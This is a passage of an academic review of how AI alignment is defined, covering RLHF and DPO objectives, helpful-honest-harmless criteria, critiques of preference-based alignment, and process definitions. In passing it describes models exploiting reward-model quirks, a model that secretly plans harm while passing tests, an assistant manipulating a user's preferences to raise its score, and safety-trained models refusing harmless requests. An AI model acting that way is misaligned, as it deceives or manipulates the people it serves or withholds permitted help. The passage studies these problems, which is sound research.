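Yao, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values*, distinguish three levels of what models should be aligned with: instructions, preferences and values. If someone asks a chatbot for a resignation letter, a model aligned with instructions writes one. A model aligned with preferences writes one that people like, perhaps polite and well organised, without being told what they like. A model aligned with values follows principles about what is good for humanity as a whole, so it might refuse to include a false accusation against a colleague.

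Yao and colleagues consider values the most advanced goal, partly because preference data is often inconsistent. But some of the training they list under values works much like training on preferences, with people comparing answers, except that they are asked to look for helpfulness or harm. Constitutional AI is more distinctive because a model criticises and rewrites its own harmful answers according to a written list of principles, and engineers then train a model on the results.

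Wang, Bi and colleagues (2024) name four methods in the title of their survey, *A Comprehensive Survey of LLM Alignment Techniques: RLHF, RLAIF, PPO, DPO and More*. They sort techniques by reward model, type of feedback, reinforcement learning strategy and optimisation method. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model does the comparing. PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is a general-purpose learning algorithm. It would also train a model to insult people if the reward model favoured insults, so it is an alignment technique only when someone has already chosen a suitable reward.

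### What the standard objective rewards

These surveys name different targets for alignment, and *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) names another, human intentions. But RLHF optimises the same objective function whichever term a survey uses.

It starts with a reward model. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to tell their boss that they are looking for another job. Answer A advises waiting for an offer, and answer B advises telling the boss now. A hundred people compare the answers, and 75 prefer A. A common assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that

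`P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))))`

where x is the prompt and r is a score for each answer. Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices as likely as possible. To give a probability of 75%, A's score has to exceed B's by ln 3, or about 1.1.

Engineers then train the language model to earn high scores without changing too much. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective, which is to choose the policy π_θ that maximises

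`E_{x∼D, y∼π_θ(y|x)}[r_φ(x, y)] − β D_KL[π_θ(y|x) ‖ π_ref(y|x)]`

- x is a prompt from the collection D, and y is an answer.
- π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and θ stands for its parameters.
- r_φ(x, y) is the reward model's score for that answer, and φ stands for the reward model's parameters.
- E is the average over prompts and the model's answers.
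- π_ref is the original model, as it was before this stage of training.
- D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have drifted from the original's. It is zero if they are identical.
- β sets how much the drift costs.

Shen and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the model may learn to produce gibberish that the reward model happens to score highly. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty keeps the answers varied and close to the kind that the reward model can score accurately.

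The formula sets the pooled judgment of whoever compared the answers as the target, and it doesn't refer to values, expectations or intentions. If three quarters of the raters preferred answer A to answer B, and the original model was equally likely to give either, the policy that maximises the objective gives A 75% of the time when β is 1, 90% when β is 0.5, and more than 99.99% when β is 0.1. With a small β, hardly any user will see B, even though a quarter of the raters thought it was better.

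The pooled figure also doesn't show why people disagreed. The gap would be 1.1 whether 75 people firmly preferred A and 25 firmly preferred B, or all 100 were unsure and each had a 75% chance of choosing A. Because the average is over comparisons, someone who makes a thousand has ten times the influence of someone who makes a hundred.

The penalty makes the original model part of the target too. If the original model gave B 90% of the time and β is 1, the new model would still give B 75% of the time, although most raters preferred A.

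*LLM Post-Training* (2025) recommends reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) as cheaper and faster than paying people to compare answers. The target is then another language model's judgment instead of people's, though the formula looks the same.

### The same target without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model. The policy that maximises the standard objective has a known form:

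`π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)`

Z(x) is a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

`r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)`

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt. Engineers can therefore replace the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula with the language model's own probabilities, and train it directly to predict which answer people preferred. In the job example, with β at 1, moving from 50–50 to 75–25 makes the difference between the two log ratios ln(0.75/0.5) − ln(0.25/0.5) = ln 3, which is the gap that the reward model had to learn.

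Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters and found that it worked at least as well as RLHF with PPO on summarising, dialogue and controlling the sentiment of a text. DPO is much simpler to run, but it still trains models towards the raters' pooled judgment.

### Helpful, honest and harmless

Shen and colleagues took their three goals from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. Askell and colleagues define an AI as aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless (HHH). They chose these words because they are simple and memorable and seem to cover most of what people want from an aligned AI.

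- A **helpful** assistant makes a clear attempt at any harmless task, as concisely and efficiently as it can. It asks for details it needs. Ideally, it also redirects people who have a bad plan, such as building a website in assembly language, which is meant for programming a processor almost directly.
- An **honest** assistant gives accurate information with the right degree of confidence, so that it is correct 80% of the time when it claims to be 80% sure. It must also be honest about what it can do. Imitating a humble expert isn't enough, because the model's limits differ from the expert's.
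- A **harmless** assistant is not offensive or discriminatory, even by implication. It politely refuses to help with dangerous acts, and takes care when its advice could have serious consequences. Askell and colleagues accept that people and cultures differ about what is harmful.

An appendix to Askell and colleagues' paper relates helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to a more general idea, that two agents are aligned to the degree that they rank outcomes in the same way. An assistant that was always helpful, honest and harmless towards a group would probably be highly aligned with it. Askell and colleagues leave open whether the rankings should reflect preferences, wellbeing or something else, whose rankings count, and how to combine them. If one person asks for help building a bomb, a refusal makes the assistant less aligned with that person and more aligned with everyone nearby. They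 say that whoever deploys an AI must take responsibility for how alignment is defined.

They also admit that they settled on three criteria partly for convenience. If withholding a benefit counts as harm, helpfulness and harmlessness become one criterion, and honesty follows from it as long as people value honesty. They considered a fourth H, "handleable", for an assistant that responds to feedback and carries out instructions as people intended. This is close to controllability in RICE.

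To measure progress, Askell and colleagues wrote a small set of tests in which a model picks the better of two responses, and shared it through BIG-Bench, a public collection of tests for language models. The next year, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) produced much more data, this time for training, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two responses at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with a task and picked the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, so that training could discourage it.

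Bai and colleagues deliberately let the workers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves. At one stage, roughly 20 people had supplied about 80% of the data. The workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The two criteria also conflicted. A reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other, though one trained on both could handle both.

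Bai and colleagues didn't collect a separate dataset for honesty. They told the workers that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to check many facts, and the workers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. The reward model still scored 86% on the HHH tests, compared with a reported human average of 75%, but it was confidently wrong on three of them, all failures of honesty. In the worst case, the question is how US presidential elections work. One response is an admission of not knowing, and the other is a fluent explanation that gives the number of electors as 270 instead of 538. The reward model scored the fluent response much higher. Bai and colleagues suggest that this may be because researchers had written that response, whereas all the training examples came from models.

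In 2023, Yao and colleagues described HHH as one of the most widespread criteria for alignment. It has since become a common default for data too. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) gives HHH as its example of the values that training data should capture. *Alignment is Localized* (2025), which looks for the parts of a small model that encode human preferences, uses 80 pairs of responses from what it calls the "Helpful–Harmless–Honest" dataset. That dataset mostly records which answers a group of crowdworkers found helpful or harmful, although its name suggests that it covers all three criteria equally.

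### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The biggest change in training has been the use of verifiable rewards, which are given for solving problems with checkable answers, such as sums. Surveys have had to decide whether training with these rewards counts as alignment. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) treats alignment and reasoning as separate settings, and *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) treats alignment as one phase of a model's lifecycle. The 2024 survey with four methods in its subtitle is now titled *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* and covers verifiable rewards too. "Post-training" is a better name for such a collection of methods because it describes a stage of training without implying that the training succeeded.

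Training a model to solve maths problems correctly does not make it harmless. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) points out that nobody is sure what other behaviour this training produces. DeepSeek gave its R1 model a further round of preference training for safety, but later studies found that reasoning models had become less safe.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) divides alignment into three kinds. Preference alignment concerns what users expect, including tone. Value alignment concerns agreement with broad human ethics. Safety alignment sets hard limits, such as refusing malicious requests, even disguised ones. Unlike Yao and colleagues' scheme, this one treats safety as a separate category, which makes it easier to describe a chatbot that pleases users but fails on safety. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) says that current methods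 will probably need adjusting for software agents that interact with one another, because the methods were designed for exchanges between a model and a person.

Other recent work objects to using a pooled judgment. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) asks whose values models are learning and warns against a "Silicon Valley default". It favours pluralistic alignment, in which a model can represent many people's values. A steerable model adapts to a particular group or culture. A distributionally aligned model gives each answer as often as a population does, so it would answer B to the question about the boss a quarter of the time. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, found that models can learn to match people's survey answers, including on new questions in the same area, but may lose other abilities,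 such as creativity.

This is useful for simulating a survey but a poor standard for a chatbot that answers factual questions. Rafailov and colleagues observe that if half the population believes a myth, a model should learn that the myth exists but not assert it in half its answers. A single average is also a poor guide to questions on which people reasonably differ. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) cites evidence that training against one reward model tends to make outputs more uniform, which is expected when β is small.

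*Taxonomy MultiObjective Alignment* (2025) argues that any single score implicitly settles trade-offs between goals. Models trained only to be helpful tend to agree with users who are wrong, while models trained mainly for safety refuse harmless requests. Keeping several scores makes the trade-offs visible, though someone still has to choose among them.

### Why a method cannot define its own success

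There is a good case for definitions that engineers can train and test against, because different teams can use the same data and compare results, and students can learn the steps. Askell and colleagues argue that a broad definition such as HHH (helpful, honest and harmless) also makes measurement easier, because it encourages examiners to try many kinds of challenges. If a model keeps failing, researchers at least learn which problems are hardest.

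Completing alignment training doesn't show that a model is aligned. Yao and colleagues report that many studies measure alignment by the average score from a reward model, sometimes one trained on the same dataset, and find that the score rises during training. This is expected, since training is designed to raise it. Ouyang and colleagues relied mainly on people, who rated answers to prompts from customers whose prompts were not in the training data. This is a better test, but it still measures what raters approve of.

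Bai and colleagues tried a more independent check. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained a language model against one and graded it with the other. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, so some of the apparent improvement wasn't real. This method can detect a language model that exploits the quirks of one reward model, but not a mistake that the workers share, because both halves of the data come from the same workforce. For example, if none of the workers click on links, both reward models will learn to give high scores to responses with broken ones.

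This objection applies less to HHH as a set of criteria than to HHH as a dataset. The answer about 270 electors is inaccurate whatever score it gets, and anyone can look up the right number. Verifiable rewards provide a similar independent check for sums, but not for the question about the boss.

Neither kind of check would expose a model that performs every task perfectly while secretly planning something harmful. Shen and colleagues' definition counts such a model as misaligned because its inner objective is wrong. But when they wrote their survey, much of the work on inner alignment was still theoretical, and most of the tested methods they listed dealt with outer alignment. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) covers more recent attempts to find harmful reasoning inside a model and change it directly, but it also describes barriers to fully understanding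 large models.

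## The assumption that values are preferences, and its critics

Anyone who describes RLHF as alignment with human values assumes that people's preferences can represent their values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (*Philosophical Studies*, November 2024) call this way of thinking "preferentism", a term they borrow from the philosophy of welfare. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, traces this thinking partly to economic theories that use preference satisfaction as a proxy for welfare, on the grounds that people are better off when they get more of what they prefer.

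Preferentism, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues define it, consists of four theses:

1. People act roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, and a utility or reward function can represent those preferences.
2. Rational agents maximise expected utility (the average utility of an action's possible results, weighted by their probability), and designers should hold AI systems to that standard.
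3. An AI system is aligned with one person if it satisfies that person's preferences as far as possible.
4. An AI system is aligned with many people if it satisfies their combined preferences as far as possible.

They describe these as a cluster of views and say that most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them. For example, the reward-based definitions of Hadfield-Menell, Brown and their colleagues require a human with a reward function and a robot that acts on it.

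### What choices reveal

Suppose Irene, who is 78, is choosing a retirement home with the help of an AI assistant. Over the past year she has turned down three of every four invitations to her daughter's house. Researchers who infer preferences from behaviour often assume that the probability of a choice c follows the rule

`P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])`

where E[U(c)] is the expected utility of the choice and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is 0 the person chooses at random, and when it is very large they almost always choose what is best for them. With two options and a β of 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model again, and Irene's record implies that staying in is worth about 1.1 more to her than a visit. The assistant may conclude that she would rather not live near her daughter.

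Her record fits a β of −1 equally well. Visits would then be worth 1.1 more to her than staying in, and she would tend to choose whatever she liked less. This is a bizarre explanation of Irene's choices, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result showing that even a preference for simpler explanations can't rule out such theories.

As with the nurse's damp basements, there may also be a more ordinary explanation, such as a station with no lift near her daughter's house. The formula treats departures from the best choice as random noise, which averages out over enough choices, but a missing lift affects every choice in the same direction. So do systematic biases, such as minding a loss more than enjoying an equal gain. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling people as making sensible use of limited time and attention, and giving more weight to decisions they thought about for longer. This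 helps more with hasty choices than with choices affected by practical obstacles such as a missing lift.

Reward functions also represent commitments poorly. Suppose Irene promised her late husband that she would keep their dog. A reward function adds up scores for separate moments, so it can't capture what is wrong with giving the dog away in June unless the description of June includes the promise she made in January. A utility function can score whole histories instead, but then it can fit any behaviour. For example, a function that assigns 1 to exactly what Irene did and 0 to every other history fits her behaviour perfectly but can't be used to predict what she will want next.

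People can't always rank their options. Irene could live at Ash House, near her daughter, or at Beech House, near friends she has known for fifty years. She prefers neither, but they aren't equally good. If they were, a slightly larger window at Ash House would make her prefer it, and it doesn't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between poverty in a democracy and material security in a country without political freedom. A utility function gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so it can't represent two options when neither is better and they aren't equally good. Li cites two experiments in which about half the participants made choices inconsistent with standard models of rational preference.

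Even a complete and accurate ranking leaves out people's reasons. Suppose Irene and her neighbour both prefer Ash House to a third home, Irene because of her daughter and the neighbour because of the garden. If the daughter moves away, Irene may change her mind and the neighbour won't. A system that recorded only their rankings couldn't predict this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose modelling decisions in three steps, in which people evaluate the options by each value they care about, weigh those values against one another where they can, and then choose. On this model, preferences come from values, and a system that learns only the preferences may be unable to extend them to a new case.

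### Whether a rational agent must rank everything

One could accept all this about people and still think that a fully rational agent would rank every pair of options. The usual argument is the "money pump". Irene has a room at Ash House. Someone offers to swap it for a room at Beech House, and she agrees because she can't rank the two. They then offer her a room at Ash House that is smaller than her first. She can't rank that against the Beech House room either, so she agrees again and ends up with a worse room than she started with.

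Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that Irene can avoid this without ranking the two homes. She only needs a rule against accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down, which excludes the smaller room.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think AI systems might also be better with gaps in their preferences. An assistant that ranked everything would favour one of the two homes even though Irene hasn't formed a view, and might nudge her towards it. Suppose an assistant scores 10 for booking a tour and 4 for talking through a hard decision, and tries to maximise its total score across all conversations. It then has a reason to get Irene to ask for tours. They propose that it rank outcomes within a given series of requests but have no preference between different series. They admit that nobody knows how to engineer this at scale. It may also not be enough, because an assistant could keep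 the number of tours the same but steer Irene towards conversation on days when a tour would go badly.

They also object that expected utility is a standard for pursuing aims, whatever those aims are. A swindler could meet it perfectly.

### When preferences change

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept preference matching in some cases. When people buy groceries or plan a trip, they usually know how to trade quality against cost, and a reward function can represent that trade-off well enough. Preference matching becomes a problem when a system helps someone with many parts of their life over a long period.

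If Irene changes her mind because she learns that Beech House floods, the assistant can aim at what she would want if she were well informed, which is one of the targets Gabriel considers. But if she moves to a home where nobody visits, she may adapt and stop wanting visitors, as the nurse may have adapted to damp flats. Her new preference is no better informed than the old one, so it isn't clear which one the assistant should serve.

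Manipulation is a worse problem. If the assistant keeps remarking on how busy Irene's daughter is until Irene wants to live somewhere else, and then finds her a place there, it has satisfied her preference. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a definition based on satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that gets compliance by shaping what they want. Fixing the target in advance, as Großmann advises, would exclude preferences produced by manipulation, but also those Irene acquired by making new friends, so someone needs a standard for judging how preferences form.

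### Adding up many people's preferences

The best-known argument for combining preferences is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that every person and the AI system maximise expected utility, that they all hold the same beliefs, and that the system prefers x to y whenever everybody does. Then the system's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

`U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)`

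Harsanyi also argued that the weights should be equal. But it is hard to say what equal weights mean, because choices don't fix the scale of anyone's utility. Suppose Irene assigns 1 to a quiet lounge and 0 to a television, while another resident assigns 0 to quiet and 2 to the television. The television wins by 2 to 1. If we triple Irene's numbers, they still describe the same choices, but now quiet wins by 3 to 2. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think we can sometimes compare people's utilities. If one person's refusal to wear a mask saves them some inconvenience and makes another person severely ill, the illness clearly matters more. But that judgment needs a moral justification that utility theory doesn't provide.

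Researchers may also collect the wrong kind of preferences. If they ask users whether they would enjoy a language model that produces copyrighted short stories, most may say yes. Adding up these answers measures the users' own enjoyment but leaves out the claims of the copyright holders, to whom Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would consider giving a veto. Similarly, if most raters don't recognise antisemitic tropes, a model trained on their pooled judgments of harm will probably repeat those tropes. One remedy is to choose raters from the groups most likely to suffer the harm, who also tend to know more about it.

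A single system that served all of humanity's preferences would also have to solve a planning problem too large to compute. Its developer would have to give up commercial and national interests to build it, and the system would concentrate enormous power in one place.

### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to align each AI system with standards that suit its social role. For a self-driving car, these include the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. It would tell Irene when it wasn't sure what she wanted, and help her compare Ash House with Beech House without pretending to know which was better. It would let her values change without trying to direct the change, and it wouldn't lie to other applicants to get her a room. Such an assistant still has to learn Irene's preferences, but the standards determine how it may act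 on them.

Different roles can call for different standards even when people share the same principles. In Li's example, nurses' training may emphasise holistic care and speaking up for patients, while physicians may focus more on diagnosis and treatment. A system trained on their pooled preferences might suit neither role.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think RLHF already works partly in this way, although researchers describe it as learning preferences. When a company asks raters which answer is less harmful, their choices are evidence about harmlessness, a standard the company chose beforehand, rather than about which answer they would like to receive.

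Under contractualism, the people with a stake in a system would negotiate its standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give three replies to the concern that these people may fail to agree. First, designers can use standards that people would hypothetically agree to. Second, where a system hardly affects outsiders, each group can have its own standards. Third, where a system could do outsiders serious harm, people have strong reasons to agree on at least minimal safety rules. The third reply is the weakest, because the parties who expect to gain most from a dangerous system have the least reason to negotiate.

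### How common the assumption is

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) audited research papers for their theories of value. They started with four highly cited "seed" papers: one from 2017 on reinforcement learning from human preferences, and those by Askell, Bai, Ouyang and their colleagues on training language models. They collected 576 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024 that cited the seeds, and sorted them by citation count. After discarding those that used the term only in passing, they kept 94. Two annotators from the team read each paper and answered thirteen questions about it.

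This table gives some of the results and how often the annotators agreed. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Finding | Share of papers | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% | 0.54 |
| Lets preferences stand for values | 82% | 86% | 0.47 |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84% | 0.37 |
| Names no specific group whose values to follow | 91% | 80% | 0.30 |
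| Neither defines nor describes values | 79% | 75% | 0.22 |
| Describes values without their social context | 66% | 53% | 0.24 |
| Treats values as unchanging | 53% | 51% | 0.13 |

Annotators agreed only weakly on whether a paper defines value at all. They agreed on 75% of the papers, but would have agreed on about 67% if each had answered "no" at random 79% of the time. On whether values are unchanging, they agreed about half the time, as they would have by tossing coins. Smart and colleagues put the average agreement at around 85%, but the fifteen figures they report average about 70%. They acknowledge that their questions are hard to answer with only two options and that they didn't resolve every disagreement. The results on preferences and measurability are more reliable.

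The choice of seed papers is a bigger problem. All four are about learning from preferences or human feedback, so papers that cite them are likely to use the same methods. Philosophers and researchers on norms have less reason to cite them. The 82% is therefore a better measure of the literature around RLHF than of alignment research in general. Smart and colleagues find the 87% unsurprising, because RLHF involves maximising a reward.

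The seeds matter less for the finding that most papers don't say what values are, since a paper on RLHF could easily include a definition. Dönmez and Falenska found similar vagueness in a different archive. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) also criticizes researchers for rarely addressing the difference between values and preferences explicitly.

The audit also asked annotators to classify each paper's values as revealed preferences or prescribed principles. A paper in which raters pick the less harmful answer has elements of both. If Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right about RLHF, some of the papers in the 82% use preference data to teach a principle, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't object to.

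### The case for preferences

Preferences are easier to observe than values. An assistant can record which homes Irene asks to visit again, but not what dignity means to her. Relying on preferences also lets people judge for themselves what is good for them. If the assistant serves Irene's interests or society's norms instead of what she wants, somebody else has made that judgment for her. There are also well-understood ways to combine preferences, such as voting, whereas nobody knows how to combine reasons.

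Defenders can also account for many of the counterexamples by broadening what preferences are about. Irene may prefer a life in which she keeps her promises, and she may prefer to change her mind because of new facts rather than constant nagging. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that preferences can cover whole histories and can depend on what other people want. Options that a person can't rank are more of a problem for utility functions than for preferences, since a set of preferences can leave some options unranked relative to each other.

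But this defence broadens "preference" to cover things that can't be inferred from behaviour, which gives up much of what made preferences attractive. Nobody can watch Irene choose between ways of changing her mind, so an assistant would have to ask her which she prefers, or work it out from her reasons.

Pattison (2025), in *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, defends learning from comparisons. Political philosophers distinguish ideal theory, which first works out what perfect justice would be, from non-ideal theory, which starts with actual injustices and reduces them step by step. Pattison argues that RLHF is non-ideal because raters can tell that one answer is more hateful than another without a theory of the perfect answer.

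Pattison also argues that an ideal can mislead. If a treatment needs two drugs taken together, taking one is closer to the ideal than taking neither, but it may be worse for the patient. An ideal may also be redundant. If it breaks down into principles that are each worth following, people can follow those principles without it. In a later article in *Philosophy & Technology*, Pattison concludes that preference-based alignment has a robust normative foundation.

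Pattison's defence of RLHF as a method is a good reply to anyone who thinks engineers must settle moral philosophy before training a chatbot. It is less effective against Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who don't ask for that. Comparisons reduce only the harms that raters notice, so further rounds with the same raters won't remove the antisemitic tropes they missed. Calling that gap a failure requires an idea of harm that goes beyond what the raters prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept preferences as "proxies for our values, but not targets of alignment". Pattison's defence is compatible with that view, but it doesn't show that alignment means satisfying preferences.

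### Attempts to use values and norms directly

One approach is to attach reasons to preferences. Edelman and colleagues distinguish "thin" values, which come with little justification, from "thick" ones, which include information about why they deserve to guide a system. On a thin account, Irene's wish to avoid her daughter counts the same whether it came from reflection or from the assistant's remarks, whereas a thick account would require asking where it came from.

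Others have developed contractualism. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that AI systems follow principles people would accept after fair deliberation. Since nobody can hold a full deliberation for every decision, systems would use simpler approximations when time or computing power is short. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) puts the idea into formal logic. A program simulates a negotiation in which everyone affected by an action can give reasons for or against it, based on their values, and then compares the strength of those reasons. If the assistant considered exaggerating Irene's frailty to move her up a waiting list, the person she would overtake could object that this is unfair. The program doesn't have to count how many people would like her to get the room, but someone still has to decide how strong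 each reason is.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a system of actual contracts, enforceable by machines, for businesses that use AI agents. It presents this as an implementation of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' approach that doesn't depend on an agent's benevolence or preferences. A contract can bind an agent whose motives nobody understands, but contracts have gaps, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield pointed out, and they usually protect the people who sign them better than they protect anyone else.

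These proposals tend to rely on preferences again. *Resource Rational Contractualism* assumes that fair agreements maximise "mutual benefit", which it measures by people's preferences or welfare. It also mentions other possibilities, such as principles that nobody could reasonably reject. If an agreement is based on people's preferences, bad preferences can make it a bad agreement.

Jha and colleagues make this objection to contractualism in general. They reject preferentism too, but they think the deeper problem is that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often damage society. Suppose the residents of Ash House all want to keep out people of another religion. If only residents negotiate the standards for the AI system that handles admissions, they may write the exclusion into those standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could reply that the excluded people are stakeholders and belong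 in the negotiation, but including them helps only if they have enough power to refuse such terms. Jha and colleagues want a minimum set of objectives that no negotiation can override, and they accept that it would rule out a vast number of preferences that people actually have.

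## Definitions of alignment as a continuing process

People's preferences and values change while they use AI systems, which is a problem for any definition that compares a system with a fixed target. Two teams of researchers who reviewed the literature redefined alignment as an ongoing process that involves both people and AI systems, rather than a property of a finished system.

### A review of 172 papers

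McKinlay and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for computer science papers on value alignment and related topics up to November 2023. They kept 128 of the 734 results and added 44 papers from the bibliographies, for a total of 172. A single coder labelled passages in the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of all 172, and then in the full text of 85, chosen mainly because they dealt with building aligned systems. The coder created the labels while reading and grouped them into six themes: the motives for research on value alignment, its challenges, values themselves, how people and machines think, how they work together, and how to design and test systems.

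McKinlay and colleagues conclude that researchers share a rough idea of value alignment, but that their definitions are "diverse and often shallow", if they give any. Some definitions concern objective functions, some concern the match between norms and values, and others state a broad goal without saying how to pursue it. The reviewers name three papers that lack a definition but don't count how many do. A count would probably underestimate how common this is, because one of the conditions for including a paper was that it tried to define value alignment.

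Only one person did the coding, so there is no measure of whether someone else would have found the same six themes, although the data is public and another team could check. Scopus leaves out most workshops and many computer science conferences, and McKinlay and colleagues excluded online forums and similar platforms. Their search ended before most of the recent work on aligning language models. They looked at some of that work later and thought it raised the same problems.

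### McKinlay and colleagues' definition, clause by clause

Suppose a local newspaper uses an AI assistant to draft articles, and its editor, Nadia, checks them.

McKinlay and colleagues define value alignment primarily as "an ongoing process", because values change at several speeds. Teasing the losing side may suit a football report but not an obituary that the assistant drafts a minute later. Over a few months, Nadia may come to care less about speed and start to mind that every article sounds the same. Over centuries, the values of whole societies change. Many countries now ban duelling, which was once an accepted way to defend one's honour. The process has two groups of activities. In identification and operationalisation, people express their values and developers turn them into something a machine can act on. In calibration, people check the results and correct them, which may reveal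 that they left out a value or a group of people. Ji and colleagues also describe a repeating cycle of training and checking, but theirs aims at a sufficient level of alignment, whereas McKinlay and colleagues define alignment as the repeated process itself.

The process takes place "between humans and autonomous agents", so alignment isn't only something engineers do to a machine. McKinlay and colleagues expect people and machines to adapt to each other, but don't think the machine should always give way, because it usually acts for somebody else. If the assistant keeps adding a friendly mention of an advertiser, Nadia's real disagreement may be with the publisher who set it up.

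The aim is to express and implement "abstract values in diverse contexts". Fairness is one such value, but it doesn't by itself determine how many lines the assistant should give a candidate with hardly any support. Someone has to translate it into a goal, a norm or a feature that the assistant can measure. McKinlay and colleagues call this contextualisation and consider it critical, but admit the process is currently vague.

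Another clause mentions the "cognitive limits" of people and machines. People get tired, can't imagine every case in advance, and find it easier to react to an example than to state what they value. For machines, the review gives the example of game-playing agents from 2017 that needed complete retraining before they could pursue a new goal. This example is dated, because a language model often needs only a new instruction.

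Finally, the process has to balance conflicting ethical and political demands. Nadia's readers may want the names of everyone who appears in court, while a man acquitted of theft wants the paper to leave his out. McKinlay and colleagues don't expect a system to be aligned with everybody and think some misalignment is tolerable. A program that makes inoffensive pictures some users dislike does little harm, but one that recommends harsher jail sentences for one group does serious harm.

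These clauses explain why alignment is difficult, but they don't specify what would count as success. A process that "aims to" implement people's values and never manages it still fits the definition. Two other wordings in the same paper don't make the criterion for success clear either. One describes a process of identifying, operationalising and calibrating values, followed by a list of complications. The other describes value alignment as enabling people and machines to interact in ways that support competing and changing values, which at least includes a result.

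The method may explain the omission. The definition largely combines themes drawn from a body of research, and these themes reflect what researchers work on but can leave out the purpose of that work.

### Aligning AI to humans and humans to AI

Hua Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) reviewed a larger and different set of papers in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. (Tianhao Shen led the 2023 survey of language model alignment.) They started with 34,213 publications from January 2019 to January 2024, mostly in machine learning, language processing and human-computer interaction. A keyword search reduced these to 2,136, and closer screening left 411. Two members of the team coded each paper and agreed 78% of the time, not adjusted for chance agreement.

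"Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment" criticizes researchers in machine learning and philosophy for often treating alignment as static and one-way. It proposes bidirectional human-AI alignment, which consists of two connected processes, each with two research questions.

| Process | Question | Some of what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Aligning AI to humans | Which values matter, and how do people specify them? | Rankings, written principles, conversation, the options people discard |
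| Aligning AI to humans | How can developers build those values into AI? | Training data, customised models, evaluation |
| Aligning humans to AI | How do people learn to understand and criticise AI? | Education, explanations, audits, adjusting one's trust |
| Aligning humans to AI | How do people and societies change their behaviour? | Working with AI, AI tutors, effects on jobs, regulation |

Shen and colleagues use "aligning humans to AI" to mean that people should understand AI, criticise it, work with it and adjust to it, not that they should adopt a machine's goals. Part of this involves a match between what someone believes about a system and what the system does. For example, if an assistant nearly always gets dates right but invents 4% of its quotations, a user should check the quotations more carefully than the dates. Shen and colleagues also include the effects of AI on jobs, which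 don't involve a match of this kind, so "alignment" here is the name of a very wide research area.

The review can't show that the literature itself divides into these two processes, because the team's six screening questions already covered both. They included how to improve people's understanding of AI and how to design interfaces for working with it. The sorting does reveal gaps, since few papers dealt with teaching people the general skills needed to use AI well, and most studies of collaboration assumed that the AI was less capable than the person, which is often no longer true.

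Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) presented a later version as a position paper at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The paper refers to aligning humans "with" AI instead of "to" it, and describes this as supporting people's cognitive, behavioural and societal adaptation. Other researchers have adopted the framework. For example, *DoubleAgents* (2025) treats alignment as continuing co-adaptation, and describes a system whose users keep revising its rules for coordinating with other people, the tone of its emails and the conditions under which it must stop.

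### What a process definition gains

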